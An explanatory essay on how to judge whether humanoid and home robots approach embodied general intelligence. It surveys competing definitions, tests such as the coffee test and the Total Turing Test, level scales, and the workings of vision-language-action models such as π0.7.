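# Autonomous robots with their own goals and personalities: when they might arrive and how to recognise artificial general intelligence in a body

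## The question and the terms it needs

An autonomous robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them without a person steering it. Engineers have built such machines for decades, including robot vacuum cleaners, warehouse carts and, more recently, self-driving cars. Each does one kind of job, chosen by its makers or owner. Writers have long imagined robots that can do most of what a person can do in the physical world and that have aims and characters of their own. Nobody has built one. Several companies make humanoid robots, which walk and are roughly human in shape, and as these reach workplaces and homes, people will have to judge how close any particular one is to the robots of fiction.

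Suppose a woman rents a humanoid robot for a month. It walks in, greets her by name, and on the way to the kitchen explains a clause in her lease that has puzzled her. It takes six cups out of the dishwasher and puts them in the right cupboard. Then it says it would like to water the plants before starting on the pans, because it enjoys being by the window. She wonders whether it is generally intelligent in the way she is.

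Several quite different machines could have produced what she saw. An ordinary phone chatbot could have explained the lease. A person in another city, wearing a virtual-reality headset, could have moved the cups remotely. A writer could have supplied the remark about the window to make the robot likeable. Tuesday Labs, a New York start-up that takes deposits on a two-legged home robot, has a former Pixar animator advising on the robot's personality, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of robotics news. Living with a real robot has so far been less smooth than in the imagined scene. The historian Emily Kate Genatowski lived for a year with a humanoid that weighed 60 kilograms and broke the crockery, and no company would insure it, as Alvy (2026) reports in *Convivir durante un año con un robot humanoide implica algunas «cuestiones prácticas»*.

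### Competence, own aims and recognisability

The woman's question combines three others. One is about competence, meaning what the robot can do, across how wide a range of tasks, and how reliably. For this question, range matters more than peak performance. *π0.5* (2025), which introduced a robot model from the company Physical Intelligence, says the biggest challenge in robotics is not agility but generalisation, the ability to do even a simple task correctly in a new setting or with new objects. A dance routine on a flat stage is the same every night, whereas finding a shirt by touch in a crammed gym bag, which people can do, is a slightly different problem each time.

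Whether a robot has goals of its own is a separate question from how skilled it is, and evidence of one does not settle the other. A robot butler that carried out every request perfectly, but stood still when nobody asked for anything, would be highly competent without having any goals of its own. Having goals does not require that kind of skill either, since a cat has them and cannot unload a dishwasher.

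An observer may also be unable to tell which abilities and goals a robot has. In October 2026 the Chinese manufacturer Unitree released a promotional video in which its H2-X humanoid fights off an intruder and lifts a car off a trapped victim. *Media Monitor* noted that the video never shows whether an operator was steering. The Bloomberg columnist Thomas Black (2026) writes in *These Humanoid Robots Will Bring Clarity to All the Hype* that the staged backflips and group dances in such videos are usually remote-controlled by a human or preprogrammed. If an operator is steering, the competence and aims on display are partly the operator's. Conversely, a robot could have abilities that it has no occasion to use in a short meeting.

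### The vocabulary

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means an AI system that matches people across most kinds of thinking. People dispute whether it must also have physical skill, partly because they disagree about what intelligence is. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) argues that intelligence needs grounding, roughly a connection between symbols and the things they stand for, but not a body. One objection is that a system without a body would lack physical intuition. The paper replies that a system could be intelligent without knowing anything about the physical world, and that it could in theory acquire physical intuition without a body, although having one would make this much easier. This argument matters less when judging a robot, because asking about intelligence in a body already assumes physical skill. The term that fits here is *embodied AGI*, which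 means a robot that performs diverse, open-ended physical tasks and interacts with people at about human level. A *general-purpose robot* is less ambitious. It is meant for many different tasks, including ones its makers did not prepare it for.

*Towards general embodied intelligence* (2026) defines an agent as *embodied* if it has a physical body that enables both sensing and motor control. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) is stricter and requires a closed loop, in which perception guides action, the action changes the surroundings, and the change feeds the next perception; installing a large model on a robot does not by itself produce this loop. It also holds that embodied agents gain their skills through exploration and physical feedback rather than passive intake of data. Read strictly, that requirement would exclude much of current robotics. For example, Figure, a Californian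 maker of humanoids, reports in *Project Go-Big* that its robots learned to navigate cluttered real-world spaces after training exclusively on first-person video of people. It seems better to define embodiment by the loop and to describe how a robot learned separately.

The *policy* is the learned function inside the loop that turns what a robot senses, and what someone has asked it to do, into movements. Figure's *Helix* describes a fast policy network that outputs robot actions 200 times a second, and a slower network that handles high-level goals and passes its interpretation of the situation to the fast one. Together they form a *vision-language-action model*, a neural network that takes images and words and produces robot movements.

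*Pretraining* means training a model on large, varied data before adapting it to particular tasks. Engineers pretrain language models mostly on text. For robots, Figure is building a pretraining dataset with the help of Brookfield, which owns more than 100,000 residential units, so that a model can learn first from human behaviour and then from robots.

*Zero-shot* means without training data from the place, the object or the task in the test, and the term is misleading unless the speaker says which of these is new. Figure announced that its Helix 2.5 model had completed 56% of zero-shot trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, as Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. The homes and objects were new, but Figure had trained the model on the same chores elsewhere, as the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 explains in *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*.

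*Teleoperation* is the remote control of a robot by a person. It has two uses, which look the same to a casual observer. During training, people steer robot arms, often through virtual reality, so that a system can record good movements. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can't Survive in the Real World* describes this as one of the field's two main ways of getting data, along with simulation. Once a robot is in service, an operator may also steer it to do jobs it cannot do by itself. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, reports that the firm 1X, which sells the home humanoid NEO for $20,000 or $499 a month, planned for operators to steer it at first because it could not yet work fully autonomously. Operating the robot this way also lets a stranger see inside the customer's home.

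### Carrying out a task and choosing one

The word *autonomy* causes the most trouble. In robotics it usually means that a robot carries out its task without human control. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), for instance, uses "autonomy stacks" for the layered software that lets a robot operate, and suggests that future robots may use large pretrained models as an adaptable core in place of software built separately for each task. This usage does not address who chose the task. A robot that folds towels all day without an operator is autonomous in this sense, even though its owner assigned the work.

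Autonomy in choosing is a different property, and acting without an instruction is weak evidence for it. The Walker S2, a factory humanoid from the Chinese company UBTECH, can swap out its own battery without being told when, but the aim presumably came from its engineers. Black reports that Agility Robotics, an American maker of warehouse humanoids, designed the latest version of its Digit robot to put down its load and squat when it meets a safety situation it does not understand. An onlooker could easily mistake the squat for caution or even fear.

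An *own goal* is an aim that the robot selected or can revise itself, and that it pursues without a current instruction. The aim may have an outside origin, because a definition that ruled this out would exclude human aims too. People don't choose to get hungry, but they can put off a meal, fast for a cause, or decide that something else matters more. The ability to revise an aim is the main criterion for robots as well. Many cases fall between own goals and assigned ones. A robot told to tidy a house has to decide what counts as out of place and where to begin, so it selects many small goals, all of which serve a larger goal that somebody else set.

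*Personality* means a pattern of conduct that differs between individuals and stays stable across time and situations. A warm voice that every unit of a product line shares does not meet that definition.

### Moravec's paradox

Reasoning has proved easier to automate than perception and movement, a pattern known as *Moravec's paradox*. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers without much trouble, but that giving them even "the skills of a one-year-old" in seeing and moving about was difficult or impossible. For a chess-playing robot, working out a move that beats a grandmaster is easier than physically moving the piece. The woman who heard a good explanation of her lease was inclined to expect physical skill as well. That would be reasonable with a person, since nearly everyone who can explain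 a lease can also put away cups, but machines have developed these abilities in a different order.

Moravec's explanation was that natural selection has worked on sensing and moving for roughly a billion years, but on abstract thought for perhaps less than 100,000. People use the older skills unconsciously and so well that they seem simple, while abstract thought feels hard because humans have not yet mastered it.

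In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI, Erdil (2024) argues that a skill's age alone doesn't explain how hard it is for machines to match. Basic communication is also very old, yet computers communicate with one another at far higher bandwidth than people do. Erdil adds a second condition, so that a skill will be hard to match if it is old and if doing it better greatly improved survival and reproduction. Seeing and moving meet both conditions.

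Erdil also supports his argument with estimates of storage and computation. The brain has around 100 trillion synapses, which would take up 100 terabytes at one byte each, while the human genome holds a few hundred megabytes. Genes therefore cannot specify the strength of every connection. They can specify the brain's architecture, its way of learning and some instincts, and the individual has to learn the rest. Erdil estimates that a brain performs between 10<sup>14</sup> and 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second, about as many as one H100, a processor common in AI data centres. Over the roughly one billion seconds before the age of 30, this adds up to between 10<sup>23</sup> and 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The leading AI systems of 2024 used at least as much computation in training, and much more data. If people still moved and saw better than these systems, he argues, the advantage had to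 come from the brain's algorithms, and it should be largest in the abilities that evolution had selected for longest and most strongly. Erdil calls the picture speculative, and its weakest step is the inference from "people still do this better" to "evolution optimised this more".

The other usual explanation is that robots have far less recorded movement to learn from than language models have text. Video is of limited help because footage of a person doing something does not give the detailed motions, as the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg points out in the Scientific American article. The same article cites the AI researcher Yann LeCun's estimate that a four-year-old has seen 50 times more data than the biggest language models of the time were trained on. That estimate compares raw visual signal, much of it repetitive, with text, so it is better read as a sign of how differently children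 and chatbots learn than as a measure of how much data robots lack.

Erdil suggests that the order surprised people because they judge a task's difficulty by how much individuals differ at it. One mathematician may be ten times as productive as another, while nearly everybody can cross a cluttered room, so mathematics looks harder than walking.

In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, a January 2026 essay in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that the paradox is neither true nor useful. He says nobody has ever tested it. A test would need a fair sample of all tasks, but researchers mostly discuss tasks that people find easy and machines find hard, such as football, or the reverse, such as searching the web. They ignore the many tasks that are easy for both (measuring the brightness of an image, playing noughts and crosses) or hard for both (predicting hit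 songs, reading undeciphered scripts). Leaving those out guarantees that what is easy for people will appear hard for machines, and vice versa. The paradox has also been a poor basis for forecasts. Computer vision was a standard example of a problem that would stay hard until deep learning brought a sudden improvement around 2012.

This objection is strong against the paradox as a general law but weaker against the narrow historical claim. Researchers badly wanted machines that could reason and machines that could grasp things, worked on both for decades, and achieved reasoning well before grasping. In the same essay, Narayanan called superhuman AI reasoning a myth. AI's mathematical results in the following months count against that, although mathematics allows automatic checking, and he had proposed the lack of such checking as one possible limit. The vision example is still a good reason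 not to infer from the paradox that capable robots must be far away.

### Software and robots at the end of 2026

Erdil's essay listed software engineering and the abstract parts of mathematics among the work that AI would automate early, and plumbing, surgery and car repair among the work that would take longer. Two years later, the prediction about software looks right. AI models, working alone or in large teams, often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. They have also solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, including, in November 2026, the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 bearing on how the prime numbers are distributed. Their performance is less consistent when nobody can easily check the answer.

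Humanoid robots are at a much earlier stage. Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026) reports that some five million robots work in factories, but humanoids make up a tiny part of the world's robots. Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, estimates that customers installed about 20,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025, that the number actually working is in the low thousands, and that buyers wanted most of the others for entertainment. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), an investment site's article, quotes that estimate alongside the accounts of Agility Robotics, which took in $174,362 in the first half of 2026 but sold no robots. Agility has a $300 million order for 1,000 machines from a single related party. Vargas (2026) writes in *Home robots can already walk* that the hardware of 1X's NEO is impressive,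 but that the robot still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores. Tesla has begun early production of its Optimus humanoid but does not expect to deliver any to outside customers until around the end of 2027. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* that in October Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, named the outstanding problems as the AI, the electromechanical design (above all the hands), and making sure that the robot does not wear out after a month of use.

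## Choosing a standard for general intelligence in a body

If Tesla solved all three problems, people would still disagree about whether Optimus was generally intelligent, because they use different standards. One well-known test requires a robot to make a cup of coffee in a stranger's kitchen, another requires it to do everything a human can do, and several definitions of AGI don't include physical skills.

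### Tests that call for a body

The mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in 1950 in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer, and the computer passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1991), in *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, objected that people can do much more than write to each other, such as recognise, handle and describe things in the world. His *Total Turing Test* therefore requires a robot that can do everything real people can do, among real objects and people, in a way that a person cannot distinguish from how a human does it. The robot's appearance matters little. Turing hid the computer so that its looks would not bias the judge, but Harnad thought this was no longer necessary because audiences had grown fond of the robots in *Star Wars*.

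Harnad wanted a complete test because a partial one admits too many wrong answers. Countless false laws of motion would fit some movements of some objects, and only requiring a law to cover all motion rules them out. Similarly, a program that only plays chess is unlikely to work the way a mind does. In a later paper, *Minds, Machines and Turing*, he arranged such tests in a hierarchy of five levels: fragments of human ability (t1), written conversation (T2), full robotic ability (T3), a match in the fine detail of inner workings (T4) and total indistinguishability (T5).

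The Total Turing Test measures likeness to people as well as ability. A robot that could do every household job would still fail if its arms bent in ways a person's can't. This standard suits Harnad's purpose, which was to explain the human mind by building one, better than it suits a buyer or a regulator. Passing the test would not prove that the robot had a mind, because a machine with no experiences could behave the same way. Harnad accepts this and replies that people have no better evidence about one another.

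The Nvidia researcher Jim Fan described a looser version in 2025, the *Physical Turing Test*. Someone leaves the house in a mess after a party and comes home to find it clean, with dinner on the table. The robot passes if the owner cannot tell whether a person or a machine did the work. The owner sees only the result, so the robot can move in any way that gets the job done, but the test cannot distinguish an autonomous robot from one that an operator steered remotely. The test also involves no conversation and does not show whether the robot could do a different job.

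The *coffee test* is much smaller. *What is AGI?*, an explainer from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, traces it to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who predicted in *PC World* in 2007 that no robot would ever manage to enter an unfamiliar house and make coffee there. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) gave the test rules. The testers put the robot at the door of an ordinary home. The householder has agreed to take part but has no connection with the robot's makers and no special knowledge of robots. The robot has to knock or ring, explain why it is there, and wait to be invited in. It then has to find the kitchen, the coffee and the equipment, make coffee to the householder's taste, and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically.

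Much of the difficulty comes from the tasks around making the coffee. The robot has to understand a finger pointing at a cabinet, avoid colliding with pets, and respond sensibly if it has knocked on the wrong door or is unwelcome. If part of the coffee-maker is missing, it has to work out whether that matters, since a drip pot works without its top but a percolator doesn't.

According to Adams and colleagues, a ten-year-old could pass in the vast majority of homes after a week of watching and practising in different kitchens. They also thought a robot could hardly cheat, because nobody could afford to program the movements for every combination of coffee-maker, cup and worktop. The only economical approach would be to build a robot that could learn, and it could then learn any similar chore.

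This prediction about engineering costs now looks doubtful. Figure's robots completed over half of their trials in unfamiliar homes, but they had already practised the chores elsewhere. Large-scale training can therefore let a robot use a skill in a new home without enabling it to learn new skills. MIRI draws a similar lesson from self-driving cars. An AI scientist in the 1960s might have taken such a car as a sign that AGI had arrived, but Google built one using shortcuts, such as mapping almost every road in advance.

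Two years before Wozniak's remark, the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson proposed a far broader test in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* His *employment test* requires machines to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and it measures progress by the fraction of those jobs they can do acceptably. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* reproduces his sample of 22 jobs, which includes roofer's helper, dishwasher, home health aide and small engine repairer, but also paralegal, computer programmer and marriage counsellor. The sample also includes housekeeping cleaner, a job that covers the coffee test as a small part. MIRI notes that Nilsson later relaxed the requirement, so that machines need only be *capable* of automating the jobs. He reasoned that many present jobs will disappear anyway, as buggy-whip manufacturing did.

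The fraction can be a misleading measure of progress in robotics, because only about eight of the 22 jobs are mainly manual and software alone could raise the score a long way. A set of specialised machines, one for each job, could also raise it. In a passage that Adams and colleagues quote, Nilsson argued for general-purpose systems that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs, but his score does not require them. MIRI considers the opposite objection, that no single human could pass the vocational exams for a long list of jobs. It replies that a generally intelligent machine with near-perfect memory and no need for sleep could train for all of them.

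A question on the forecasting site Metaculus has become a standard for general AI because its author had to specify what would count. *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020) sets four criteria. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to identify it as a machine, answer exam questions across many subjects, and solve programming problems like those in job interviews. It must also assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, given suitable actuators and readable instructions.

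The exam criterion has become easier. Manifold's copy of the question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, still has the older wording, which requires at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, which preserves the page as of March 2026, includes only the average requirement. The model car criterion is the same in both.

The model car is a narrow test of physical skill. It requires patience and fine finger control, but one successful demonstration is enough, and the wording does not prohibit developers from training the robot on that kit. The robot need not enter an unfamiliar place or work around people. The question can also resolve without a demonstration if the developers credibly state that their system meets the criteria. The question's best feature is the requirement that the system be unified. For example, the system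 should be able to name the parts and report its progress while it builds, which rules out a chatbot packaged with an unrelated assembly machine.

### Definitions that leave the body out

Two prominent definitions of AGI do not require physical ability. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, grades systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can do. A "competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, and the scale continues up to superhuman. The tasks required for AGI are cognitive and include learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. On this account, physical ability makes a system more general but is not required.

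*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, requires an AGI to match the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, from a psychological theory of human intelligence and gives each a tenth of the total score. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, scored a little under 60% overall and zero for storing long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out touch and motor skill because, they argue, these reflect the quality of a machine's sensors and actuators rather than its mind.

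That reason is weaker than it sounds, because comparing a robot's own policy with a human operator on the same machine gives a rough idea of how much of a failure comes from the hardware and how much from the control. 1X, for example, planned to have remote operators do the chores that its NEO humanoid could not yet do alone, using the same arms, hands and cameras. If a person can load a dishwasher through a robot's body and the robot's own policy cannot, the robot lacks the skill to control its body. Poor hardware would limit the operator as well.

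Other definitions exclude the body for practical reasons. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* proposes a test in which a computer does work tasks as well as a skilled human, using what a remote worker without a webcam would have. It argues that businesses quietly weaken the definition of AGI before announcing they have achieved it, and that work somebody would pay for is harder to redefine. LEAP, an expert forecasting panel, asks when AI will outdo the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times what a person costs (Lee, 2026, *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*). Forecasts made under such definitions don't predict when a robot will be able to clean a bathroom.

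### Whether intelligence needs a body

Some researchers think these definitions omit the source of intelligence. Harnad compares a machine that knows only words to someone trying to learn a language from a dictionary written entirely in that language. Each definition leads only to more words unless the reader can already connect some of them to things. He calls this the *symbol grounding problem*, and he thinks people solve it because they can see, touch and pick out the objects that words refer to. Evolution seemed to support him, since many species can move and perceive without language, but he knew of none that had language without those abilities.

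Harnad also had an answer to the philosopher John Searle's *Chinese Room* argument. Searle imagined a program that could correspond in Chinese so well that nobody suspected a machine. He knows no Chinese, but he could carry out all the program's rules by hand and still understand nothing, so he concluded that running the program cannot by itself produce understanding. Harnad thought this argument worked against the written test but not the robotic one. A robot has to see as well as manipulate symbols, and seeing involves physical sensors, not just rules. If Searle left out the sensors, he would not be doing everything the robot does, and if he used his own eyes instead, he would really be seeing.

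The roboticist Rodney Brooks gave the body a still larger role. In *Intelligence without Representation* he argued, as *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* summarises it, that robust competence could arise from a close coupling of perception and action, without an elaborate inner model of the world. In *Embodied Intelligence*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) add evidence from animals and children, and conclude that embodiment is the most promising route to AGI. A body's shape, weight and friction help to move it, so the brain doesn't have to control every detail, and infants learn how objects behave by handling them. This evidence concerns how animals and infants became intelligent, so it cannot rule out other routes to AGI.

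Yann LeCun argues that training on text alone will not produce human-level understanding, and he often compares what a four-year-old has seen with the text a chatbot was trained on. His objection is more about training data than about having a body, so a system without a body could meet it by learning from video how the physical world behaves.

The opposing view is that software is already generally competent. Harnad found it hard to imagine a machine that could chat coherently about objects indefinitely on the basis of "hearsay", and language models now do something very close to that. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* goes further. In August 2025 the analyst firm defined AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning skills, collaborating and building its own tools, and it has since declared that software meets this definition. Few would accept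 the label on that evidence alone, but what software can do in programming and mathematics in 2026 makes it hard to maintain that a machine needs a body to reason.

The recent history of robotics supports the same conclusion. Engineers following Brooks's approach designed robots around particular bodies and jobs. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* describes how robots later became more general, when vision-language-action models brought in knowledge from images and text on the web. Robots therefore benefited from training done without a body. A defender of Harnad can answer that the web is full of descriptions by people who had handled the objects, so the grounding came second-hand. This is plausible, but it gives up the claim that each intelligent system needs its own body.

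Robert French, in *Peeking behind the screen*, thinks that bodily experience is essential but that a robotic test is unnecessary. He thinks a lifetime in a human body leaves traces in how people associate ideas, and that well-chosen written questions can bring them out. For instance, a judge might ask whether it is worse to step on a wet patch in socks or on a crumb in bare feet. Language models have since passed short text-only Turing tests, although French was writing about a rigorous one. Even if he is right that written questions can detect bodily experience, they don't test whether a candidate can do physical tasks such as putting on socks.

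Someone judging a robot does not need to settle whether a mind can develop without a body. That is a factual question, and evidence from the last few years favours the view that much of a mind can. Including physical skill in the definition of AGI is a choice about how to use the word, and for robots the term "embodied AGI" already includes it.

### Two ladders

A pass-or-fail test is of little use for robots that are partway to general intelligence. *Toward Embodied AGI* (Wang and Sun, 2025) and the November 2026 survey *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* both propose a scale of levels, numbered much like the one for self-driving cars. Wang and Sun grade a robot on four dimensions: the range of senses and other channels it can use, its humanlike cognition (including self-awareness and a grasp of social relationships), its ability to respond in real time, and how far its skills generalise.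 The survey's levels depend mainly on what people still have to do.

| Level | Tasks, in Wang and Sun | Four dimensions, in Wang and Sun | What the robot does, in *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* | What a person does, in the same survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | (no such level) | (no such level) | Copies a person's movements | Steers every movement |
| L1 | One well-defined task | Senses: partial. Humanlike cognition: no. Real time: no. Generalises to unseen surroundings | Performs single skills, such as a grasp | Breaks the task into steps and orders each one |
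| L2 | Combinations of predefined tasks | Senses: partial. Humanlike cognition: no. Real time: no. Generalises to similar tasks | Completes one predefined task in a controlled setting | Watches all the time, ready to take over |
| L3 | Many kinds of task, but unreliable on entirely new ones | Senses: full. Humanlike cognition: no. Real time: partial. Generalises across limited task types | Follows ordinary language through several steps, with moderate variation | Steps in on request, within a time limit |
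| L4 | A broad range of unseen tasks | Senses: full. Humanlike cognition: partial. Real time: yes. Generalises to open tasks | Carries out long jobs in its domain and checks its own work | Sets missions and deals with reported problems, without going to the site |
| L5 | Most of what people need day to day | Senses: full. Humanlike cognition: yes. Real time: yes. Generalises to open tasks | Works in the open world and keeps learning | States goals and preferences |

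Wang and Sun placed the robots of early 2025 between L1 and L2. GraspVLA, one of their examples, could grasp objects under new lighting, against new backgrounds and at new heights, but could do nothing else. Figure's Helix came close to L2 because it could break an instruction into parts and share the work between two robots. They thought Physical Intelligence's π0.5 had made more progress with new places than with the new kinds of task that L3 requires. They also found that most systems took in a whole instruction before acting, which made it hard to adjust when the situation or the request changed.

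*Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* puts vision-language-action models at L3. These models can handle new objects, wording and layouts, but the survey describes them as fragile because they do not check whether a step has worked or diagnose why it failed, so small errors accumulate until the robot is stuck. Robots improved between the two publications, but most of the apparent gain arises because the two scales number their levels differently. Following a request through several steps counts as L3 in the survey but only as L2 for Wang and Sun, who were already writing about the same family of models.

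The survey found no published evidence that anyone had explicitly validated sustained, unattended operation at L4 across a broad domain. A company could have such a robot and keep the results to itself, but it would have strong commercial reasons to publish them, because customers want robots that work for weeks without attention.

Neither ladder has a level for robots with their own goals. At the top of the survey's ladder, people still supply the goals. At the top of Wang and Sun's, the robot knows who it is and what its objectives are, but it exists to meet human needs and isn't required to have chosen those objectives. Their top level, L5, also combines competence and self-awareness, which are better judged separately. A robot that could do any household job safely and without help would miss L5 if it lacked self-awareness.

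### A robot that can only make coffee

A robot could make good coffee in any home and still be unable to learn a new chore. It could knock, introduce itself, ask about milk, find the cups and serve the coffee in the living room, all without an operator or other help. Yet it might still be unable to water a plant after its owner had shown it how ten times.

This robot passes the coffee test but cannot learn similar chores. The test was attractive because Adams and colleagues expected that a robot able to pass it could also learn them. The robot would fail the Total Turing Test if someone asked it for something else, such as toast. It scores close to zero on Nilsson's employment test, because even a barista has to clean the counter and deal with complaints. It could not produce the clean house and the dinner in Fan's example, although a guest who found only a cup of coffee on the table might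 well believe that a person had made it. It fails the Metaculus criteria, whatever its exam results, because it cannot build the model Ferrari.

*Levels of AGI* would class the robot as a narrow system, though possibly an excellent one. Its score from Hendrycks and colleagues would hardly depend on its ability to make coffee. If its makers had installed a leading language model for conversation, the robot could score well on reasoning and general knowledge but lose marks for failing to retain what its owner taught it, and it could get the same score without arms.

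The two scales rate a robot that only makes coffee very differently. Wang and Sun would place it at L1, or at L2 if finding, brewing and serving count as separate tasks, because all its abilities belong to one small predefined set. On the scale in *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence*, it could qualify as L4 in the domain of coffee, provided that it recovered from its own mistakes and needed no supervision. Both ratings are reasonable, because the first scale mostly measures how much a robot can do and the second measures how little help it needs, and a robot can do a single job very well without help.

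A second robot has never seen a coffee machine and would fail the coffee test today, but it can learn any household chore in an afternoon if someone shows it how. It would probably pass the test a week later, and most people would call it the more intelligent of the two. The coffee test would be much more informative with an extra stage in which the householder picks a chore that the robot's makers did not know about and teaches it to the robot.

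### Which standard for which purpose

A business deciding how many staff to keep beside its robots needs the survey's ladder of human roles and a precise statement of the domain, because "L4" alone could mean L4 only at making coffee. Wang and Sun's four dimensions are more useful to researchers who want to know which abilities are lagging, as long as they report each dimension separately. The definitions by Morris and colleagues and by Hendrycks and colleagues are suitable for assessing the language model inside a robot or comparing it with a chatbot. For settling a bet, it matters more that the rules are published than that they are good, and the Metaculus question has published rules. Metaculus still listed the question as open in 2026. Harnad's test is suited to deciding whether to treat a robot as having a mind. It is the only one of these standards that a robot would fail for lacking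 aims of its own, since having aims is among the things people do.

The employment test is the best starting point for judging whether embodied AGI has arrived, but it needs some changes. The list should contain only jobs that involve physical work or dealing with people face to face. A single model of robot should attempt them all, learning each one as a new employee would, from colleagues and practice, without help from its engineers. This would take months, so it makes sense to screen robots first with the coffee test, which takes a morning. A robot that cannot find the cups in half of the homes it visits is not ready to work as a home health aide.

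## How a robot turns sight and speech into movement

A robot asked to "put the cup in the sink" in an unfamiliar kitchen receives images from its cameras, sound from a microphone and readings from its joints. Many times a second, it has to turn these into a command for every motor. Many of the leading systems do this with a vision-language-action model.

### From the request to the motors

The words reach the model as text, or as sound if it accepts audio. For sight, π0.7, which Physical Intelligence introduced in April 2026, uses up to four cameras: one facing forward, one on each wrist and sometimes one at the back. The model also receives up to six earlier frames from each camera, a second apart, which helps with tasks that depend on what has just happened (Ai, Amin and colleagues, *π0.7*, 2026).

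Engineers start from a pretrained vision-language model, which can already recognise a cup in a picture. π0.7 began as Gemma 3, a Google model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network).

The robot then needs a first step, which the older π0.5 model writes itself. Physical Intelligence explains that, given the instruction "clean the bedroom", π0.5 might write "pick up the pillow" and then generate the movements for that phrase. For the cup, the phrase would be something like "pick up the cup". In π0.7, a second network of the same design writes these phrases, or a person can supply them by telling the robot what to do at each step.

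The robot then computes a *chunk*, a block of 50 commands that covers one second of movement on most of the company's robots. It carries out only the first 15 or 25 commands before replacing the rest with a new chunk based on fresh images, so the arm can change course in under a second if somebody nudges the cup. The robot keeps moving while it computes the new chunk. Ai and colleagues simulated computing delays of up to 240 milliseconds during training so that each chunk would join smoothly onto the last.

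Each command gives either a target angle for every joint or a target position for the hand. If it gives a hand position, a geometric calculation finds the joint angles that put the hand there. A simple controller then drives each joint towards its target, much as a damped spring would. Once the gripper has closed on the cup, the phrase changes, and the cycle repeats until the gripper opens over the sink.

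The computer that runs the robot's model may be inside the robot or far away. Google DeepMind (2026) designed its Gemini Robotics On-Device model to run inside the robot. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a service that lets customers adapt the company's latest models to their own robots and run them in the cloud. A robot that stops when its internet connection fails may therefore depend on a model in the cloud rather than a human operator.

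### A probability over movements

Researchers write the policy as a conditional probability:

*π*<sub>θ</sub>(*a*<sub>t:t+H−1</sub> | *o*<sub>t−T:t</sub>, *C*<sub>t</sub>)

This is the probability of the next block of commands, given what the robot has recently sensed and what someone has asked it to do. *π* is the policy, and *θ* is its parameters, of which π0.7 has about 5 billion. The command at time step *t* is *a*<sub>t</sub>, so *a*<sub>t:t+H−1</sub> is a run of *H* commands starting now, where *H* is 50. The bar means "given". The observation *o*<sub>t</sub> consists of the camera images and joint positions at step *t*, and *o*<sub>t−T:t</sub> covers the present step and the *T* steps before it. *C*<sub>t</sub> is the context, which in the simplest case is an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink". Training adjusts *θ* to make the recorded movements as probable as possible,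 by maximising the average logarithm of this probability over the whole dataset.

π0.7 has a richer context than its predecessors. During training, each recording comes with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5, and a label for any stretch that contains a mistake. This let Ai and colleagues train on clumsy and failed attempts without making the robot clumsy, because at run time they always ask for quality 5 and no mistakes. When they left the labels out, the model did worse on every task in the comparison.

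A policy can also learn to ignore the sentence. If every cup in the training data went into the sink, the images alone are enough to predict the movement, and the robot will put the cup in the sink whatever its owner asks for. Ai and colleagues tested for this. Their recordings showed robots putting rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub, so they asked for the dishes in the bin and the rubbish in the tub. π0.7 did this much better than the company's earlier models. An owner can try something similar by asking a robot that has just put a cup in the sink to take it out.

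The policy assigns probabilities to movements instead of giving a single answer, because there are usually several good ways to move. Suppose a kettle stands in front of the cup, and half of the demonstrators reached round it to the left and half to the right. A network that must output one movement, and is trained to minimise its squared distance from the demonstrations, does best by averaging the two routes, which sends the hand into the kettle. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* lists this averaging among the weaknesses of plain regression. Some earlier models, such as Google's RT-2, avoided it by dividing each movement into numbered bins and predicting them one at a time, as a language model predicts words. The bins introduce rounding errors, and predicting them in sequence is slow when a robot has many joints.

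### Flow matching

The π models generate movements by *flow matching*, which turns random noise into a chunk of commands in a few small steps. To make a training example, the algorithm takes a recorded chunk *a* and a chunk of random numbers *z* of the same size, and blends them:

*x*<sub>s</sub> = (1 − *s*)*z* + *sa*

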